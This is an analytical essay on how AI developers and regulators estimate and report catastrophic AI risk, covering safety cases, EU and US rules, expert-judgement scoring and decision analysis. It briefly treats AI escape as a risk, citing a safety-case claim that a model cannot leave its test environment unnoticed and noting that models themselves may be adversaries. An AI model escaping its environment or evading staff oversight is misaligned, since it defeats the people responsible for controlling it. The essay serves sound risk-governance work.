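OpenAI has also begun to adopt safety cases, which companies in aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

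OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends this approach to the whole life of a model. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Google DeepMind had already committed in 2025 to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its critical levels.

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company". It then sets out the narrower claims that would make the main claim true, for example that the model can't leave its test environment and that staff would notice if it tried. Each of these needs evidence. This is considerably better than a single label because a critic can attack a particular claim instead of the general conclusion.

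But a safety case does not have to include a probability, and a long argument can seem stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 66%. Claims that back one another up, so that the conclusion survives if one fails, make the conclusion more likely. A reader who sees only words such as "likely" cannot work out how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

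### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter covers these risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused.

The chapter comes closer to the clinical standard than any American rule. For each systemic risk, a company must:

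- model how the harm could come about, with methods that are at least state of the art
- estimate both its probability and its severity
- decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty

The second requirement is to estimate probability, but a company can meet it without stating a probability, because the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples include a one-word score such as "moderate", a pair of phrases such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a range of percentages set against a range of losses in euros.

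Companies normally define risk tiers to decide what risk is acceptable. These tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, while estimates of risk are optional. The safety margin must account for possible weaknesses in the assessment, and the Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a track record, but companies don't have to compile or publish one.

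The Code also calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The outcomes will be known within a few years, so the European Commission could score the forecasts and find out which companies tend to predict progress later than it happens.

Companies send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. They must also normally have qualified outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine companies only since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power for four months, which is too short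 a time to show whether it will accept "moderate" as a state-of-the-art estimate.

### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment that describes the role of any outside evaluators. They must also explain how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, but the law doesn't prescribe what those thresholds should be. Jackson and colleagues overstate this requirement when they describe the law as making developers set measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

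California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's risk reports use a much higher bar, with examples such as threats to human existence, and the company addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A rating of "very low" in one of its risk reports therefore does not apply to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

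The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The rule is sensible, but it may encourage vagueness, because a prosecutor could more easily show that an estimate of "1 in 100,000" was unreasonable than that an estimate of "low" was.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

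| | Probability | Range | Record of past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, but words are enough | No, but a safety margin for uncertainty | One thing to consider when setting the margin |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets both the California law and the EU Code. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its term "systemic" risk includes California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks.

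Congress has not yet set national safety requirements for AI. OpenAI has asked it for mandatory "capability-based" rules, and in the meantime supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. Capability-based rules would depend on what a model can do, so they would not need an estimate of the probability of harm.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates would inform a release decision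 but not determine it. They think regulators should ultimately set the limits, and that risk estimates could play a more direct role if they become more reliable.

For example, the biorisk panel's median estimate of the annual risk of a major epidemic was 0.3% with no assumption about AI, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a virus, and 0.4% if it did so with strong safeguards in place. Suppose a regulator would accept a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The capability would exceed this limit without the safeguards but not with them. The regulator could therefore prohibit models with this capability unless these safeguards are in place. Companies would then test the capability and the safeguards, which is much easier than estimating the chance of an epidemic.

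This approach still relies on the panel's unreliable risk estimates. If they are ten times too low, the rule permits ten times the intended risk, and capability tests will never reveal the mistake. The regulator would have to publish the estimate behind each threshold and revise it as evidence came in.

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even though the estimates are uncertain, so that companies and regulators know when they are getting close to one. They propose using Bayesian networks to calculate the estimates, and they want each threshold tied to a decision, such as halting development or restricting a release. Such a binding limit would stop a company from deciding what "significant" means after seeing its own results.

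One objection is false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable for policy, and American nuclear regulators decided in 1979 not to rely mainly on probability estimates. Reporting ranges partly answers this objection, but whoever sets a risk limit must then specify whether it applies to the median, the mean or the top of the range.

The more serious objection is that companies would choose figures that pass. SaferAI's ransomware model has nine stages at which an attack can fail. If a company lowered the attacker's chance of success at every stage by a tenth, the estimated risk would fall to 39% of the honest figure (0.9⁹), and each change would be well within the range of reasonable opinion. A company facing a delay that would cost it billions of dollars would have a strong motive to do this, and its staff might do it without realising.

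But companies can also adjust wording and capability thresholds to suit themselves. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes, and METR thinks the models of that time may have crossed the early warning threshold. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, because people wrote the early ones before they had seen the models, but an outsider can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient change. With numerical estimates, a reviewer can at least see which inputs changed and by how much, provided the company publishes them. The risk that companies will choose convenient figures is therefore a better argument for independent estimates than for none.

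### Asking insurers

Insurers could supply some of those independent estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that insurers price the most severe AI risks in the same way the US government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. The Treasury describes an attack, and insurers calculate what it would cost them.

This would make companies and officials define a disaster precisely enough to estimate its cost, which few of the documents above do. However, the risk also depends on the disaster's probability, and insurers have no special knowledge of that. If an AI-enabled cyberattack would cost $500 billion, the expected annual loss is $50 million if its yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, and $5 billion if it is 1 in 100.

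They would have a stronger reason to find out if they were selling the insurance. In the same magazine, AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil argues that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own safety auditors, because insurers would be risking their own capital. An insurer would lose money if it set its premiums too low and lose customers if it set them too high.

That incentive weakens as the disaster grows. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can't lose more than $10 billion, so it has reason to care about only a hundredth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, and it has no financial reason to care about the estimate for human extinction. Insurance would work better for smaller cyberattacks and accidents that insurers could pay for, where a few years of claims would show whose premiums had been accurate.

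## Which clinical reporting standards carry over to AI risk

Nobody will be able to check an estimated 5% chance of global catastrophe against outcomes the way an insurer checks its cyberattack prices against claims or a trauma team checks its predictions against blood tests. The table compares eight kinds of estimate on the features that determine which of the tests used for clinical prediction models are possible.

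| Estimate | Past outcomes | Similar units? | Feedback | Opponents who adapt | Source of the probabilities | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting failure after injury | 125 in 1,091 patients | Yes | Hours | No | Published research and patient data | Final probability, in new patients |
| High blood pressure in Norway | Thousands | Yes | 11 years | No | Data on Americans, later corrected | Final probability, before and after correction |
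| Reactor core melt | 5 to 10 worldwide | Partly, as designs differ | Years to decades | Only saboteurs, whom analysts left out | Failure rates and judgement | Single steps, and roughly the total |
| Canadian intelligence forecasts | 1,514 scored forecasts | No, mixed questions | Months or longer | Often | Analysts' judgement | The analysts' accuracy |
| Bioterrorist epidemic | None on this scale | Years, in a changing world | Decades or longer | Yes | Experts and forecasters | Two intermediate forecasts |
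| Ransomware against small companies | Roughly 128 a year | Fairly | About a year | Yes | Security reports, experts and simulated experts | The baseline total, roughly |
| Global AI catastrophe | None | No, there is one world | Too late to use | Possibly, including AI | Experts, forecasters and AI models | Forecasts of other events |
| Developers' risk ratings | None of the disasters rated | A few AI models, all different | None so far on the harm | Yes, possibly the models themselves | Capability tests and judgement | The reasoning, by outside reviewers |

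Researchers have properly tested the final probability only in the two medical cases. The other cases lack such tests partly because outcomes are scarce. Ransomware attacks are common, but their probability is hard to test because criminals change their methods and nobody records which attacks used AI. Reactor accidents are rare, but an analyst's estimate doesn't change how often pumps fail, so past failure rates are still useful the next year.

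### Requirements that carry over unchanged

Most of TRIPOD+AI's requirements concern what a team discloses, so the team can meet them without observing any outcomes. There is no good reason to relax these requirements for AI risk.

A risk estimate must define the event clearly enough that readers can tell afterwards whether it happened. Mandel and Barnes had to discard about a fifth of their numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear. An estimate of AI risk must also define what counts as "caused by AI". For example, few people would blame a chatbot for a theft if the criminals had used it only to correct the spelling in an email.

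**The period.** A 10% chance over a decade and a 10% chance by 2030 are different forecasts, and journalists have already confused them.

For AI risk, the equivalent of the patient population is the model and its version, who can use it, which safeguards are running and what other developers are assumed to be doing.

**The intended decision.** An estimate may be good enough for choosing between two safeguards and useless for deciding whether to release a model.

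Readers of an AI risk report need to know its method, including the inputs, the calculation, and the names or qualifications of the people who supplied the judgements. Unlike in medicine, some of these details may be too dangerous to publish, because a full account of what stops terrorists from making a virus could help them make one. The developer can give such details to a regulator in confidence, but somebody outside the company has to see all of them.

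**The limits.** These include the kinds of attack that the team left out, and who paid for the work.

A standard for reporting catastrophic AI risk should require a range around each estimate, which TRIPOD+AI does not require for an individual patient's risk. A doctor without a range can still look up how the model performed in other patients, but a regulator has no such record for estimates of catastrophe, so the range is the main guide to how far to trust them.

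### Requirements that need a substitute

Nobody can check the calibration or net benefit of the final probability of catastrophe, because both are measured against outcomes. A team can still compare its probability range with the threshold for action, but it cannot show that its estimates have led to better decisions.

A team can use near misses and intermediate forecasts to test the early steps of the estimate, but the later steps, which are often the least certain, remain untested.

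External validation needs a different substitute, because there is no second world on which to test an estimate of AI risk. The nearest equivalent is for a second team to make its own estimate without seeing the first. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of estimates of existential risk, describes two sets of researchers who used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. Their probabilities differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Someone who had read only one of the estimates would not have known how much it depended on the inputs.

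Agreement between two teams is less informative because both may have made the same mistake. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, has the same weakness.

### Testing the experts

Analysts can test the people who supplied an estimate even when nobody can test the estimate against outcomes. The best-developed method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing at Delft in the 1980s. It has been used for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and nuclear safety.

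The experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers but the experts do not. One American panel on food poisoning had to estimate how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016; the answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a best guess that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, a low value with a 5% chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

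These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Write p for these intended shares and s for the shares that the bins really catch over N questions. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy. A score near zero means that the expert's ranges are very unlikely to be calibrated.

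An expert could do well on this test by giving enormous ranges, so there is a second score for informativeness. If r is the share of the whole scale that each bin covers, the score for one question is

Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

An expert's information score rises as their ranges get narrower, regardless of the true values. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of this score and their statistical accuracy score, or zero if their statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

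Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. All three always give 50 as their best guess, and the true answers are spread evenly on either side of it. The experts differ only in how wide they make their ranges.

| Expert | 90% range | True answers inside | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
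| B | 40 to 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0 |
| C | 20 to 80 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 21% |

Expert B is the most informative but falls below a cut-off of 0.05. (In real studies, the analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.) If A, B and C put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 10% and 2%, the simple average is 4.3% and the weighted average is 1.2%.

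### Evidence for the classical model

Tests like this are badly needed. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) looked at 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05.

Researchers find it harder to establish whether the weights improve forecasts, because the quantities these studies aim to forecast seldom become known. They therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the other 20%. They repeat this for every possible split, which means 45 splits for a set of ten questions.

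Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 5 million tries. The researchers also checked whether the better experts had just been lucky, by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. With luck alone, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

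But the benefit came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found the same pattern in 33 of these studies, with performance weights giving about twice the information but somewhat lower accuracy. Narrower ranges help somebody planning sea defences, but a regulator worried about a catastrophe has more to lose from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide. For AI risk, the case for unequal weights is therefore weaker than the 42 wins suggest. The reasons for testing the experts and publishing their scores still hold.

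The way a team combines experts' ranges also affects the result. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the endpoints a common and rather severe mistake. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' best guesses was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true value of 200.

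### How far a good score can be trusted

Cooke (2022) accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that the usual ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts. In the example above, ten questions are enough to expose B but not to choose between A and C. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

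Adding questions helps less if they are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that one surprise, such as an economic crisis, can push many answers in the same direction and make a well-calibrated expert look poorly calibrated. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones. Test questions about AI are probably strongly related, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI improves.

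A more basic objection is that skill on the test questions may not extend to the event that matters. Beard and colleagues think the classical model is poorly suited to existential risk because nobody can calibrate an expert on unprecedented events, and there is no obvious way to find out how success at short-term forecasts relates to success at long-term ones. Cooke and colleagues similarly concede that their own evidence might not extend to the questions of interest if experts' scores depend on something peculiar to the test. The 2022 forecasting tournament does not resolve this, since accuracy on its short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk.

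The objection is right about the final probability but weaker against the inputs. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists studies on terrorism, political violence and the doses at which biological weapons harm people, so test questions can be found close to some very unpleasant subjects. If a cybersecurity expert does well on questions about past break-ins, that is some reason to trust their estimates for the same stage of a future attack, but little reason to trust their estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic.

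The test is also better for ruling experts out than for endorsing them. If an expert's 90% ranges miss six of ten known facts about cyberattacks, there is little reason to trust their range for an unprecedented attack. That range could still be wrong even if the others contain nine of the ten facts.

### Discrimination needs comparable units

An AUROC compares cases that had the outcome with cases that did not, so it is undefined for an estimate of global catastrophe when no catastrophe has occurred. There is no substitute for it until someone defines a case, which could be an AI model, a scenario or a year.

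AI models are the most promising things to rank by risk, provided that the event is smaller than a catastrophe. Suppose developers rate 40 models for the risk of a serious cyber incident, and criminals later use eight of them in such incidents. Pairing each of those eight with each of the other 32 gives 8 × 32 = 256 pairs, enough for a rough idea of whether the ratings put the models in the right order. The comparison would have to allow for the number of users, since a popular model has more chances to be misused, and for what developers do with the ratings. If a company withholds its riskiest model, that model causes no incident, and the high rating looks like a mistake. Doctors create the same problem when they treat the patients whom a prediction model has flagged.

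Scenarios are worse units because the analyst decides where one ends and the next begins. A ransomware scenario with a 6% chance ranks above a data-theft scenario with a 4% chance. If the analyst splits the ransomware scenario into attacks on hospitals and attacks on schools, at 3% each, both rank below data theft, even though the analyst's estimate of ransomware risk hasn't changed.

Years have natural boundaries, but incidents tend to follow a trend from year to year. If serious incidents occurred only in the last five years of a decade, any series of estimates that rose every year would score a perfect 1, even if the estimates were just the calendar years.

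Developers could therefore start collecting ratings and incidents for AI models now, and calculate an AUROC for incidents in a few years. That AUROC would not show that anyone can rank models by their risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe might have quite different causes from the recorded incidents.

### A specimen report

Murray and colleagues want risk models to support concrete claims, such as an X% probability of more than $Y in damage. Here is an entirely invented claim of that kind, reported to the standard that the previous sections suggest.

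| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 2% (the mean of the panel's combined distribution) |
| Range | 0.2% to 6% (5th to 95th percentile of the same distribution) |
| Event | Cyberattacks that do at least $100 billion of damage worldwide and would have failed without this model; an outside panel decides |
| Period | 12 months from release |
| Model and users | Version 1.0, open to the public, with current safeguards |
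| Decision | Release now, or delay for 12 months |
| Threshold | 1%, which is inside the range |
| Method | Network of nine stages; 12 experts, whose test scores are attached; the regulator holds the details that could help attackers |
| Tested | The chance of getting into a company's network, against 400 recorded attempts |
| Not tested | The number of attackers, and the final 2% |
| Second estimate | 0.8%, from a team that had not seen the first |
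| Left out | Attacks by governments; improvements in defence |
| Expires | After six months, or at the first serious incident |

The threshold comes from the costs. If delay costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion in full, it is worth paying for when

probability × $100 billion > $1 billion

which means a probability above 1%. The decision-maker needs to know that plausible values lie on both sides of this line, and what a mistake in each direction would cost:

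| If the right probability is | Expected loss averted by delay | Gain from delay, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.2 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 6% | $6 billion | $5 billion |

Delay is the better choice on average because the possible gain is much bigger than the possible waste, but it is far from certain to be worthwhile. If the panel's uncertainty is roughly lognormal, the median is only about 1.1%, and a little under half of the distribution lies below the threshold. Reporting only the median would make the decision look evenly balanced, and reporting only the mean would make it look easier than it is.

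The report must also state the assumptions behind the threshold, which can matter as much as the probability. If delay would avert only half of the loss, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a similar model, the threshold doubles to 2%, which equals the estimate. If disasters of this kind would do $300 billion of damage on average, the threshold drops to 0.33%. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. A company that would pay only $10 billion of the damage has a threshold of 10%, above the whole range, so it would be better off financially releasing the model even though society would be better off waiting.

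### Which evidence is worth buying

New evidence is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the developer can hire a team to attack the model's safeguards, and the result is equally likely to lower the risk estimate to 0.7% or raise it to 3.3%. Without the test, the best choice is to delay, at a cost of $1 billion. If the test lowers the estimate, the developer can release the model instead, at an expected loss of $0.7 billion. That saves $0.3 billion half of the time, so the test is worth up to $150 million.

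Now suppose a second study would move the estimate to either 1.5% or 2.5%. Both are above 1%, so the developer would delay either way, and the study is worth nothing for this decision. Even knowing the right probability perfectly would be worth only about $200 million if the uncertainty is lognormal, so that is the most anyone should spend on research before the decision.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and to direct further evaluations there. This is sensible, but the largest source may be impossible to test. In the specimen, that source could well be the number of attackers. Money would then be better spent on testing the safeguards, which matter a little less but which a team can test in a few weeks.

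### Choosing without an agreed probability

Some analysts would object to giving the decision-maker a single distribution. The two teams in the specimen estimated 2% and 0.8%, on opposite sides of the threshold, and no data can settle which is right. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* would call this deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the best model of how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

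Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous when the world is changing fast. In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They test it by computer in many plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the policy to succeed in more of them. Lempert also warns that misplaced concreteness can blind decision-makers to surprise.

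Similar advice has appeared for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. It also recommends that governments tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends prioritizing preparations that are useful in many possible futures, or that protect cheaply against the worst ones.

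Adding a third option to the specimen shows when this leads to different decisions. The developer could restrict release to vetted customers for the first year, which would cost $0.5 billion and avert 90% of the expected loss. Suppose also that sceptics put the risk at 0.2% and worriers put it at 6%. These are the expected costs, in billions of dollars. "Regret" is how much more an option costs than the best one available if that group is right.

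| Option | If the sceptics are right | If the worriers are right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.20 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Vetted customers first | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Delay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A decision-maker who wants an option that does acceptably under both models would choose vetted customers, which is close to the cheapest option under each model, though never the cheapest. One who prefers a single distribution must first decide how much weight to give each school. An average of 2% corresponds to a weight of about 31% for the worriers. With that weighting, the vetted-customers option has the lowest expected cost, $0.7 billion, so both approaches lead to the same choice.

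The approaches still agree as long as the worriers' weight is between about 6% and 83%. Below 6%, the single distribution favours releasing the AI model to everyone, because the large loss is so improbable. Above 83%, it favours delay. The approaches therefore disagree mainly when a risk model that most people consider unlikely, but cannot rule out, predicts an enormous loss. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe fits this description, but ransomware fits it less well, since a few years of good records could show which school was closer to the truth.

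The robust approach still relies on some judgements of probability. Suppose a third school puts the risk at 50%. If that school were right, vetted release would have an expected cost of $5.5 billion, against $1 billion for delay. Including its estimate would therefore make delay the option with the smallest maximum regret. An analyst who excludes the estimate as absurd makes an unstated judgement about likelihood.

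Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. A regulator could likewise require certain safeguards whatever the estimate, and use probabilities to decide how much more to require. The report would then have to show the sceptics' 0.2% and the worriers' 6% as well as the pooled 2%, because a reader who has only the pooled figure cannot work out how each option would do if one side turned out to be right.
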